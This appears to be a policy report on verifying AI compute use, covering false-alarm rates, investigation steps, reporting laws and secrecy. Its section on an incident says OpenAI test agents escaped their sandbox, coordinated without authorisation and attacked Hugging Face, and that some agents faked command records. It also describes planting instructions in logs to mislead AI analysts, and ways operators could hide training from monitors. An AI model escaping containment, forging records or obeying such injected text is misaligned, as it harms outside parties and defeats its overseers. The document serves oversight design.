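It is much easier for clusters to take turns on a secret run. In a 10,000-chip cluster, a 5% residual over a month could be 500 chips for the whole month or all 10,000 for 36 hours. In the second case, 20 such clusters in turn could keep the run going continuously on 10,000 chips. They would only need to transfer a 1.2-terabyte snapshot every 36 hours, which averages about 9 megabytes a second and would hardly be noticeable in a large data centre's traffic.

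A verifier should therefore record when and where unverified hours occur, as well as their total, and keep one ledger for all the clusters that the same owner or customer can use. Limiting consecutive unverified hours would make it harder for clusters to take turns. If no cluster could leave more than two hours in a row unaccounted for, the operator would have to move the snapshot 12 times a day, and each transfer would use up part of the two hours.

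## Handling alarms from many deployments

When a signature check flags hours of compute use, they stay in the ledger of unverified time until somebody explains them. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier with enough staff to investigate ten alarms a day could handle only one false alarm per 240,000 GPU-hours, a rate about 27,000 times lower.

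The 8.8-hour figure is a weak basis for planning because the chip was idle nearly all the time. If all 100,000 GPUs were serving customers, they would produce 630,000 false alarms an hour at Kimpson's upper limit of 6.3 an hour for a chip generating tokens, though the true rate could be far lower. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor meets the target of one false alarm per 240,000 GPU-hours, a verifier would need about three times that much honest operation without a false alarm. Running 1,000 chips for 30 days would provide the required 720,000 GPU-hours.

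### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose the verifier divides the 100,000 GPUs into 1,000 groups of 100 and checks each group once a day. One group is secretly training. The monitor has a 99% chance of catching it and a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each honest group. On an average day, the verifier gets 0.99 true alarms and 9.99 false ones, so only 9% of alarms are genuine. The general formula is:

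genuine share = (cheating groups × detection rate) ÷ (cheating groups × detection rate + honest groups × false-alarm rate)

Better detection would hardly help, because even if the monitor never missed the cheating group, ten out of eleven alarms would still be false. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would help more, since about half the alarms would then be genuine. If nobody is cheating, every alarm is false, so a long run of false alarms does not show that the monitor is broken.

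A monitoring system that raises many false alarms may teach people to ignore it. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to publicly available AI models, and over three weeks they used credits worth about $600,000. According to METR (2026), its staff were used to heavy use and to error messages about usage limits, many of them spurious. The key had no spending limit, and the internal dashboard did not show all staff the requests that had hit a usage limit. Staff traced the theft after they recognised that the extra use did not belong to any evaluation. Compute monitoring would likewise compare actual use with declared work. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and has tried to remove uninformative alerts.

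### Reducing the number of alarms

The simplest remedy is to wait for more evidence before raising an alarm. Suppose a monitor scores separate five-second windows and flags 5% of those with no hidden work. If flags were independent, seven in a row would occur by chance less than once in 240,000 GPU-hours, and waiting for seven would take 35 seconds. But the monitor would miss hidden work that came in bursts shorter than that.

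Real flags are not independent. The jump in Kimpson's flags on idle time, from 0.1% one day to 9% the next, suggests that whatever causes them can persist. Counting flags over a longer period would produce fewer false alarms on a day like the second. The verifier could raise an alarm only when the monitor flags more than 15% of the windows in an hour, which would rarely happen at an average flag rate of 9%. This delays the alarm by up to an hour, and each chip could secretly train for about a tenth of the time without setting it off. Across 100,000 chips, that equals the work of 10,000 chips, or about 10^25 FLOP a month at the speed assumed in the earlier examples. The verifier would have to add that tenth to the residual unless other evidence covered it.

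Chips serving one model together should behave alike, so their alarms can be pooled. In groups of 128, the 100,000 GPUs make up about 780 units, so ten investigations a day would allow each unit one false alarm every 78 days. The verifier could put probes on ten chips in a group and require at least six to be flagged at once. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false flag, the chance of six or more would be about one in 360,000. However, this rule would miss hidden work on only a few of the chips. False flags would also not be fully independent, because a software update would affect all ten probes together, so the real improvement, which nobody has measured, would be smaller.

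Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree has a similar effect. If a current probe and a network meter each wrongly flag 1% of honest groups a day, and their errors are independent, both will flag the same honest group one time in 10,000. With 1,000 groups, that is one false alarm every ten days, instead of about ten a day from each sensor. But if each sensor detects 90% of violations, both will flag only 81% of them, and a careful operator has to mislead only one sensor. A better rule would be to do a quick check of the records when either sensor raises an alarm, and to send inspectors at once only when both do.

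The verifier could also monitor a random 10% of the groups and choose a new sample every day. This would cut the number of alarms to a tenth, though the share of genuine alarms would still be 9%. A single cheating group would be monitored after ten days on average and would have a 4% chance of avoiding the sample for a month. That delay is acceptable for a training run that lasts several months but not for a violation that is over in a day. Sampling would save equipment as well as staff time only if somebody moved the sensors to the new groups each day.

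### Investigating an alarm

When an alarm goes off, the operator should have to preserve all its records for the period, including those it would normally delete. Inspectors can then work from the easiest check to the most intrusive, and stop once they have confirmed an innocent explanation.

1. **Check the sensor.** Inspectors look for gaps in the readings, test the monitor with a recording of known training, and see whether other chips on the same recorder raised alarms. Kimpson's one false alarm came from an idle chip, whose current is so small that unfiltered high-frequency noise may have dominated the reading.
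2. **Ask for an explanation.** The operator has a fixed time, perhaps a day, to explain what the chips were doing. Inspectors name the chips and hours but do not disclose the readings, so that the operator cannot fit its account to them.
3. **Compare scheduler records.** If the operator blames an emergency repair, its job log should show the chips leaving service before the alarm, and the network records should show customer traffic moving to other chips.
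4. **Re-run a sample.** Inspectors repeat some of the jobs listed for the flagged hours and check that the declared model produced the recorded outputs.
5. **Inspect the site.** Inspectors arrive without notice, compare the chips with the register, examine the running jobs and question the staff who scheduled them.
6. **Report the result.** The report classifies the alarm as explained, unexplained or obstructed. Unexplained hours remain in the residual, and obstruction goes to whoever enforces the rules.

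Most alarms should never reach the fifth step. Suppose there are ten alarms a day. If sensor checks resolve half of them, explanations and records resolve four-fifths of the rest, and re-runs resolve four-fifths of what remains, inspectors would visit a site about once every five days. These shares are invented, and measuring the real ones would require a trial on a working service.

An operator might exploit this procedure by hiding a violation among many harmless alarms. Inspectors can make that risky by choosing 5% of alarms at random for a full investigation, however convincing the first explanation is. If hidden work set off 50 alarms, inspectors would have a 92% chance of fully investigating at least one. They should also compare alarms over several months, because a "faulty sensor" on the same chips every weekend is more suspicious than a single alarm.

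### What nuclear inspectors do with an anomaly

Nuclear safeguards have a tested vocabulary for such cases. The IAEA, the UN-linked agency that inspects nuclear sites, uses the word "discrepancy" for an inconsistency in an operator's records, or between those records and what inspectors observe. Inspectors resolve a discrepancy by finding an innocent cause or another satisfactory explanation. If they can't, they may conclude that declared nuclear material is missing.

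The IAEA uses "anomaly" to mean an unusual condition that might result from a state diverting nuclear material or misusing equipment, or that prevents the agency from reaching a conclusion about the state. Its examples include a large difference in inventory, signs of tampering with its equipment, unreported changes to a site, and refusal of access. An anomaly is a reason to investigate but does not by itself prove a breach. The agency judges it together with everything else it knows about the state, and internal committees review the findings.

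Under this definition, an operator can cause an anomaly even when there is no evidence of hidden work, which is the most useful part of the definition for compute. If the operator refuses to open a room or disconnects a current probe, the verifier can no longer confirm the declaration. A compute agreement should treat this as serious even if the operator has a plausible excuse.

When the IAEA matches reported shipments of nuclear material with reported receipts, it also ignores differences below about 0.002 of a "significant quantity" (roughly the amount needed for a bomb). Applying the same fraction to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP gives 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 14,000 GPU-hours in the earlier examples. A verifier could decide not to investigate single discrepancies smaller than this, but it would still have to add them up, because 500 discrepancies of about this size would reach the threshold.

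The comparison is less helpful on timing. Inspectors can weigh a container of uranium again, but they cannot repeat last night's measurement of a chip's current, so that measurement must already be on record when an alarm occurs. The IAEA usually sends a state the preliminary results of an inspection within 60 days. In that time, 10,000 GPUs could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU's threshold. The first four steps of a compute investigation should therefore take days rather than months.

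### AI systems as analysts

AI systems could do much of the early work, and some companies already use them to sort security alarms. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, uses language models to separate real threats from the daily noise in its security data. The company says that correlating signals in this data revealed a break-in in July 2026, and that AI agents then helped reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. This is a success, but Hugging Face reported it itself, and the case does not show how many other attacks the system missed.

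The attackers turned out to be AI agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, examine what had happened. They spent six days on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from a message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They relied on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost roughly $400,000 in credits and produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis.

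Wijk and colleagues say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time without AI, but they report that the AI analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, often failed to highlight the most important findings, and tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were studying. They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes. They also could not rule out that the analysts had lied. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models involved in the attack, and came from the company under investigation.

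Linking records across operators is still mostly a proposal. An AI analyst might notice that unexplained compute hours at one cloud company begin whenever those at another end, as would happen if a secret run alternated between their clusters. The Hugging Face case shows why such links matter. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff connected the two companies' investigations partly because the same stolen credentials appeared in both. Neither company could have made the connection from its own records.

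The most ambitious idea is to let an AI analyst read an operator's confidential code and logs inside a sealed computing environment. The verifier would receive only an agreed answer, such as "consistent with the declaration", "inconsistent" or "unclear". This could help with questions that can't be answered from sensor data, such as whether a project labelled safety research is actually safety research. Wijk and colleagues' investigation is a partial precedent. They read confidential transcripts on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. But people rather than a machine decided what to release, and the investigators could report more than a verdict.

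Inspectors should discover an analyst's false accusation when they follow it up. An alarm that the analyst wrongly closes is more dangerous because nobody may look at it again. The verifier can add known violations to the queue without telling the analyst which they are. If the analyst catches all 100 of 100 added violations, its miss rate for violations of that kind is probably below 3%. People should also recheck a random sample of the alarms the analyst has closed. If they recheck 100 out of 1,000 and find no mistakes, about 30 of the 1,000 could still be wrong.

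The verifier can test whether the records are complete in a similar way. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts were missing parts, so they believed they had only a little over 90% of the agents' activity there. For compute, inspectors could pick measured bursts of power or traffic at random and check whether the job records account for them.

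Deliberate manipulation is harder to catch. An operator could put misleading comments in its code, or text in its logs that instructs the analyst to close the case. The agents under investigation may also falsify evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained false records of the commands that agents had run, although all the cases they found were small tests.

Several precautions would limit the damage. The analyst should not be able to end an investigation selected at random, and it should cite the exact records behind every finding so that an ordinary program can confirm they exist. A second analyst, built on another company's model, should examine the same evidence without seeing the first one's answer, and people should settle disagreements. The same trick might fool both models, so the planted violations should include attempts to mislead them.

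### The Hugging Face incident and the limits of compute data

OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet connection. OpenAI says the agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face to try to solve their assigned tasks, some of which may have been impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of which found an unauthorised way to communicate, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

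If OpenAI had declared this work as evaluations of the two models, most of the profile would probably have matched the measurements. The agents were doing inference with the declared models, so a signature check based on similar evaluations would have been unlikely to flag them. A re-run could have confirmed that a declared model wrote every command in the attack, but not that anyone had authorised the work.

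High compute use might have been a warning sign, because agents that keep trying use more tokens. However, OpenAI had deliberately given some agents very large budgets to test the limits of what they could do. The 1,200 agents were at most about 6% of those launched. If all the agents had equal budgets and these 1,200 used twice as much compute as planned, the total would have risen by no more than about 6%, close to the 5% overrun that the invented profile given earlier allows for evaluations. Neither report gives chip-hours, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the actual total was unusual.

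Harmful actions can also require very little compute. Suppose 700 agents each generate 100 tokens a second for three days, using a model with 100 billion parameters. This takes about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of the EU's training threshold. A residual small enough to rule out a large training run could easily contain an attack of this size.

The alerts OpenAI describes came from other kinds of data: unusual network activity in June, the failure of an internal service in early July, and suspicious use of account permissions on 19 July. After the June alert, staff traced the activity to an evaluation and advised that it did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. A compute inspector could make the same mistake by closing an alarm as soon as the operator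 named a declared job. Inspectors also need to ask whether the job was doing what its owner intended.

Answering that question requires access to what the agents wrote and did. OpenAI has an automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before an agent carries them out, but it was not in use during these evaluations. The reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions when OpenAI later tested it on a set of recorded runs from the incident, though OpenAI ran this test itself and already knew about the attack.

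Compute monitoring would have a better chance of catching agents that started an unauthorised training run or ran copies of themselves on chips declared idle, because either would change the readings regardless of who ordered it.

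## Reporting duties, institutions and the protection of secrets

An inspector can question an operator about its recent chip use only if the operator must keep records and answer questions. By December 2026, the EU and three American states had passed laws that make AI companies report on their models, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. None of these measures requires ongoing reports of compute use.

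### What operators already have to report

The EU's AI Act requires the most detail about training. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document the number of operations used in training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. A developer that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the compute, but then the energy figure can't be used to check the compute figure.

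Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment had to file their first reports by September 2024 and must now report by 15 May each year. About 400 GPUs of the kind in the earlier profile would reach that threshold, so the reports could help a verifier find sites that no AI law covers. Centres used only for defence are exempt. Operators report energy, water, waste heat and data traffic. In TechTarget's *Regulation watch*, Subodha Kumar of Temple University also lists power usage effectiveness, which is a site's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. A verifier could use this ratio to work out how much of the power measured by a facility's meter reached the computers.

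But annual totals are too coarse to reveal hidden work. If the operator of the 10,000-GPU cluster secretly trained for a month on 1,000 chips it had declared idle, it could perform about 10^24 operations. The extra electricity would be about 650 megawatt-hours, less than 1% of the 77,000 the cluster uses in a year.

The American state laws deal with catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's law follows on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. They must also send a state office a confidential summary,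 normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summary might mention compute, but the law does not require it.

Illinois has similar rules and adds an annual independent audit from 1 January 2028. Governor Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audit required by the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the developer's safety framework and its accompanying reports, so an auditor could complete it without counting the developer's chips.

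| Rule | Date of effect | Main duties | Compute or energy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, enforceable a year later | Documentation of each model; notice of models above 10^25 FLOP | Training operations, training time and energy, but no continuing reports of use |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | First reports September 2024, then every May | Annual report on each large data centre | Energy and data traffic, but not by workload |
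| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Safety framework, incident reports, summaries of internal risk | None |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | As in California, plus a statement of ownership | None, but the state office can add reporting duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | As in New York, plus an annual audit | None |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an external assessor and a board committee | None |

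New York offers the most direct legal route to compute reports, because its office may consider further reporting requirements that help safety and transparency. But the Act applies to developers, so the office probably couldn't use this power to demand records from a cloud company that only rents out chips. The revenue threshold also exempts a well-funded start-up with thousands of chips but few customers from most of the duties.

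The White House accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. According to thezvi, which reprints the full text, Microsoft and Amazon were present but did not visibly sign. Both own many of the chips that a compute report would have to cover.

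The United States came closer to collecting compute data in 2023. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require ongoing reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, models with more than 10^26 operations. Owners of clusters above a threshold of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, would also have had to report the clusters' location and total capacity. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule became final. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists the order as defunct. The reports would have shown a regulator where the largest clusters were, but not how their owners divided the chip-hours. The 30-day review in Trump's June 2026 order, described in PPC Land's *Trump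 signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, covers models before release, not compute.

### The missing infrastructure

If a line for compute were added to the existing reports, it would need a common format, because companies would otherwise fill it in differently. For example, a cloud company might report the hours that a customer reserved, while the customer reports the hours that it used. If the customer leaves its rented chips idle for six hours every night, its figure will be a quarter lower than the cloud company's, even though both reported honestly. The format therefore has to define a chip-hour, a workload class and a missing reading, and give every customer one identifier.

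The White House accord may help here, since its signers agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Competitors who agree on standards can run into antitrust law. The commentator thezvi considers the commitment close to an antitrust waiver in practice, though the accord gives no formal immunity.

Somebody also has to test and seal the meters, record who handles them, and store their readings. Storing the readings is easy. Two readings a second from 60 facility meters come to about 40 megabytes a day, and 50 chip probes taking 38,000 readings a second would fill only about 10 terabytes a month. Preventing theft and falsification is harder. As with network traffic, the operator could keep the readings while the verifier keeps only their fingerprints, so a thief who broke into the verifier's computers would get nothing useful.

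Few auditors have the necessary skills. An earlier version of California's SB 53 postponed its audits until 2030 to give a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow, according to the California State Assembly, and the final law does not require audits. California has since passed two laws to build that industry. SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, according to the California State Senate, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. A draft federal bill would have the US government license and oversee such organisations (DLA Piper, 2026). These schemes mainly concern the assessment of AI models and systems. An auditor of compute would also need to understand schedulers, power meters and cloud bills, and an accreditation body could test auditors' knowledge of these by giving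 them records with planted errors.

There is also no body that combines the reports with the register of chips. One is needed because no single auditor can add up the compute that a customer leaves unexplained at several cloud companies.

Penalties for false reports would have to be larger than those in the new state laws. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Carahsoft gives the same limits for Illinois. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue, and if the chance of getting caught is one in ten, the expected fine is only $100,000. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

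California protects staff who disclose significant health and safety risks from advanced models, according to the Governor of California (2025). That protection might not cover an engineer who knows only that their company has misreported its chip-hours, so a reporting law should explicitly protect staff who disclose false compute reports.

### Three possible hosts

Auditors appointed by the company could start soonest. Illinois bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. But the company chooses the auditor, so an auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. Each auditor also sees only its own client's records. If a company does its research with a competitor's model, each company's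 auditor sees only half of the arrangement, and both may miss it.

A national regulator could obtain both developers' declarations and cloud providers' reports of compute use. If a developer declared 10 million chip-hours and its cloud providers together reported 12 million, the regulator could demand an explanation and punish a false one. New York could fund such work because it will charge large developers a share of its office's costs. A national regulator is weakest where its own government has something to hide. It also has no power over data centres abroad, and a rival state would have little reason to believe its findings.

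An international body is the only host that might satisfy rival states. War on the Rocks outlines one for an agreement under which the United States and China would declare all training runs above a certain size. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and cluster operators to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat run by both countries would receive narrowly specified reports, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and request access to a site when the evidence suggested a breach. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what its consequences would be. They would also need help from other countries where chips are located.

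This design depends on national law for its records, so the international body would supplement national regulators. A sensible division would leave raw readings with the operator, give the regulator detailed accounts, and send the international body only what it needs to check a treaty limit. The international body could then test those accounts by checking a few sites and periods of its choice. The company's auditors would remain useful for judging whether a project labelled safety research really is safety research, because that requires more knowledge of the company than a foreign inspector is likely to get.

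### What usage data can reveal

Simple arithmetic can turn a compute report into a description of the model. The profile for 10,000 GPUs declares 2.4 × 10^24 operations to serve 12 trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, the number of parameters is:

2.4 × 10^24 ÷ (2 × 12 × 10^12) = 10^11

A competitor who saw these two totals would know that the model has 100 billion parameters, or uses that many for each token if it activates only part of its network. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model. If the company is training another model of that size, the declared 1.2 × 10^24 training operations are enough for about 2 trillion tokens of data.

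A breakdown by training method shows competitors where research is heading. Regular reports, even highly aggregated ones, may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, according to War on the Rocks. Hourly token counts could show when a large customer arrived or left, which investors would like to know before the company publishes its results.

The greater concern for governments is military use. The same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. War on the Rocks points out that a monitor could learn which facilities support national-security work, where a country is short of computing power, and how fast it could mobilise more. Removing the military jobs from the reports does not solve this. If a site has 10,000 chips and its reports cover 8,000, the gap shows roughly how much secret work the site does, and changes in the gap may show when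 a military project begins.

### Ways to protect secrets

Each of the following remedies hides something that a verifier might need.

| Remedy | What it protects | Assurance it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Single projects, customers and short-term changes | Outsiders cannot see one large run inside a total or repeat the auditor's work |
| Delayed release | Current research plans and customer demand | Readers learn of a violation after it has happened |
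| Sealed analysis | The raw records, because only an agreed answer leaves the computer | The verifier cannot follow up an unexpected clue, and must trust the program and the hardware |
| On-site access | Copies, because records stay in the building | Other experts cannot check the evidence later or compare it with another company's |

Aggregation protects each company's figure better when more companies are included. If two companies publish a joint total, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. With six, a company learns only the sum of the other five, though it may still guess the largest. A regulator can't use a joint total to enforce a cap on a single company, so it would still need separate figures.

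Delaying the report to the regulator would be dangerous, though a delay in publishing it is acceptable. The 10,000-GPU cluster could perform about 10^25 operations in a month if it did nothing but train, so a six-month delay would leave time for six runs at the EU's threshold. The company could therefore report to the regulator at once and publish later. If it also published a fingerprint of the report on the first day, readers could later confirm that nobody had changed it.

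A sealed analysis can leak confidential information through its answers, whether an ordinary program or an AI analyst performs it. If a verifier can ask whether a company's training compute exceeds any figure it chooses, it could halve the possible range with each question and narrow the total to 1/1,024 of the original range in ten questions. The operator and verifier should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit how often the verifier can ask them.

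Illinois has already chosen to let developers require that audits take place on their premises, and to let them restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are reasonable for secret designs but would be a poor rule for compute records, because an auditor without notes could not compare this month's residual with last month's or with another company's. A better compromise would let auditors take away totals and fingerprints while the details stayed on site.

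Different kinds of records need different protections. Data in published reports should be aggregated and perhaps delayed. A rival state is more likely to accept sealed analysis, and on-site access is best kept for alarms that records cannot explain. Limits on connections between groups of chips need less protection from the start, because they do not depend on recording the chips' work.

### Prepare first or regulate now

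The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues for preparing to slow AI development without yet deciding to do so. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are unsure whether slowing it would do more good than harm, especially if governments regulate badly. But an unprepared government may be unable to use a careful policy when it needs one, and public anger at AI might then produce crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres. They therefore favour steps that would be worth taking even if AI never automates much of its own research. One is funding verification technology, which would let governments that distrust each other make agreements later. They also reject measures that put cautious companies at a disadvantage or create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

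IFP wants companies to publish more about their research voluntarily. It would legally require reports on risk management and incidents, as the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would. Lifland would object that this leaves out verified allocations, which he thinks nearly every other rule depends on.

The two positions are closer than they look. Verified allocation reports would be a fairly light burden compared with a limit on development, and they would give governments useful information even if research automation stalled. They could fail IFP's test about cautious companies if only those companies reported, because competitors would learn from the reports without disclosing anything in return. Having all the large companies start reporting on the same date would address much of that concern, but it would probably require a law, which IFP does not want for this kind of information.

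The AI Futures Project's Plan A, summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, would regulate AI chips. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and chip buyers would need permission to resell them. Data centres that train AI would enter basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database and be able to prove what code they ran. Eventually, software on the chips would let either the United States or China halt them at any time.

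Astral Codex Ten answers readers who called this a "global panopticon" by comparing it to US regulation of drugs such as Xanax. That system has registered factories, registered pharmacies and inspections, and most people outside drug companies hardly notice it. Chips should be easier to regulate, because fewer and larger companies make them. Phones and laptops would be exempt, since training one leading model would take an estimated 5% to 10% of all those in the world. The price of AI chips is expected to rise by perhaps a few per cent, but their price for a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year anyway.

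Critics can also use the comparison with drugs. Drug monitoring does record individuals, because pharmacies enter each sale to a patient in a database that every doctor in the state can read. A government that can demand cloud records could start with companies renting thousands of chips and later ask about journalists or political opponents who rent eight. Exemptions may also shrink, since Plan A's supporters accept that phones and laptops might need redesigned chips or a cap on production if output roughly doubled. They also concede that the plan's ban on training new open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, would be a real loss of freedom.

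Strict limits on how compute reports are used and which customers they cover would answer much of the surveillance objection. The law could exclude customers using fewer than, say, 500 chips unless an inspector had specific evidence that they were part of a larger job, and it could forbid the use of the reports in unrelated investigations. Verifiers need data on chip-hours and ownership far more often than they need prompts, and when they must read prompts, they can read a small random sample in a secure room. These limits would protect customers better if a court could enforce them and an outside auditor checked who had searched the records.

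The fear of concentrated power is harder to answer, and it is more about control than surveillance. Whoever can halt the world's AI chips has great power over companies and other countries, whatever the original purpose. Defenders can reply that Plan A divides this power between two rivals, either of which can stop work but neither of which can force it to continue, though this does little to reassure other countries. Compute monitoring doesn't require a remote switch, however. A government could adopt the registers, meters and audits without the switch, but it would then have to respond to violations with fines, court orders or diplomacy. Monitoring can still favour large incumbents that can afford the paperwork, which is a reason to base limits on the number of chips a firm controls and to pay for meters at smaller firms.

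### When better checks make secrecy harder

War on the Rocks raises a different problem, which would remain even if every inspector were honest. States accept inspections when the assurance they gain outweighs the secrets they lose. Better analysis provides more assurance, but it can also extract more secrets from the same data. A state that notices this will offer less data, and politicians who dislike the agreement can use the resulting doubt to demand more intrusive inspections. Storing the data increases the risk to secrets, because a future AI system may be able to infer things from today's readings that nobody can infer now.

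Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why some weapons are easier to inspect than others. A missile silo is large, fixed and clearly military, while a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI clusters fall between the two because they are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips can do both permitted and prohibited work.

War on the Rocks proposes "filterability" as the remedy. The inspected side should be able to confirm what the equipment collected, what the verifier kept and whom it told, instead of trusting inspectors to ignore what they should not have seen. A meter that computed a training score inside a sealed box and then erased the readings would come close to this, but inspectors could not then re-examine an alarm. The operator could keep an encrypted copy that opened only with both sides' keys, though this would bring back some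 of the danger of storing data. According to the essay, nobody knows whether filtering can work against a determined state.

The argument is strongest between rival states. It is much weaker inside one country, where a regulator can protect trade secrets by law and companies have no alternative. Some technical improvements are still worth pursuing, because a method that gives the same answer from less data, such as a test that works with less frequent power readings, is better for both sides. Research on verification should therefore measure how much a method reveals as well as how much cheating it detects, which few experiments have done so far.

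The essay also points out that no technology can create an interest in restraint. The agreement it describes would give each side only a warning of the other's large training runs. A country that expects a small lead to become permanent may prefer to give no warning, however well the inspectors protect its secrets.

### An order of introduction

The simplest measures can begin without new hardware or an international agreement, and each stage can supply evidence for the next.

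1. **Voluntary company reports.** Companies agree on a format, publish their total chip-hours and main workload classes, and preserve the underlying records. The accord's signers could write the format at their regular meetings, but Microsoft, Amazon and other cloud companies would need to take part. At this stage, outsiders learn only what the companies claim.
2. **Independent audits.** Auditors compare the reports with bills, job logs and the cloud companies' own records. This requires accreditation, a right to take totals off the premises, and contracts that oblige cloud companies to cooperate. Companies could add compute to the external assessments they have already promised. Before relying on the results, a regulator should have two auditors examine the same records separately and see how closely their totals agree.
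3. **Trials with trusted meters.** A few operators let a verifier install its own equipment at working sites for several months. They need a promise that false alarms will bring no penalties, and the verifier has to publish its error rates. These trials can run at the same time as the audits.
4. **National reporting duties.** A regulator collects reports from developers, cloud companies and chip sellers, and combines them with a register of chips and large customers. The Chip Security Act could supply part of that register for chips abroad. This stage requires legislation, secure storage, trained staff, a right of appeal and substantial fines for false reports.
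5. **Cross-border checks.** Two or more states exchange totals, then test each other's figures at a few declared sites. They need equipment that both sides have examined, a joint secretariat, rules for access to sensitive buildings, and agreed consequences for a breach. The countries that host large numbers of chips have to join before the checks can cover a whole company's fleet.

Penalties based on sensor readings should wait until the third stage has produced reliable error rates, but penalties for forging a job log could start sooner. States could also begin talks on the fifth stage early, since agreeing on a building, a list of equipment and a procedure for visits may take longer than building the meters. A first exchange might cover one commercial data centre without military customers in each country. Its success would reveal little about the sites that governments most want to hide,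 but it would show what each side could learn from the other's readings while the stakes were still low.
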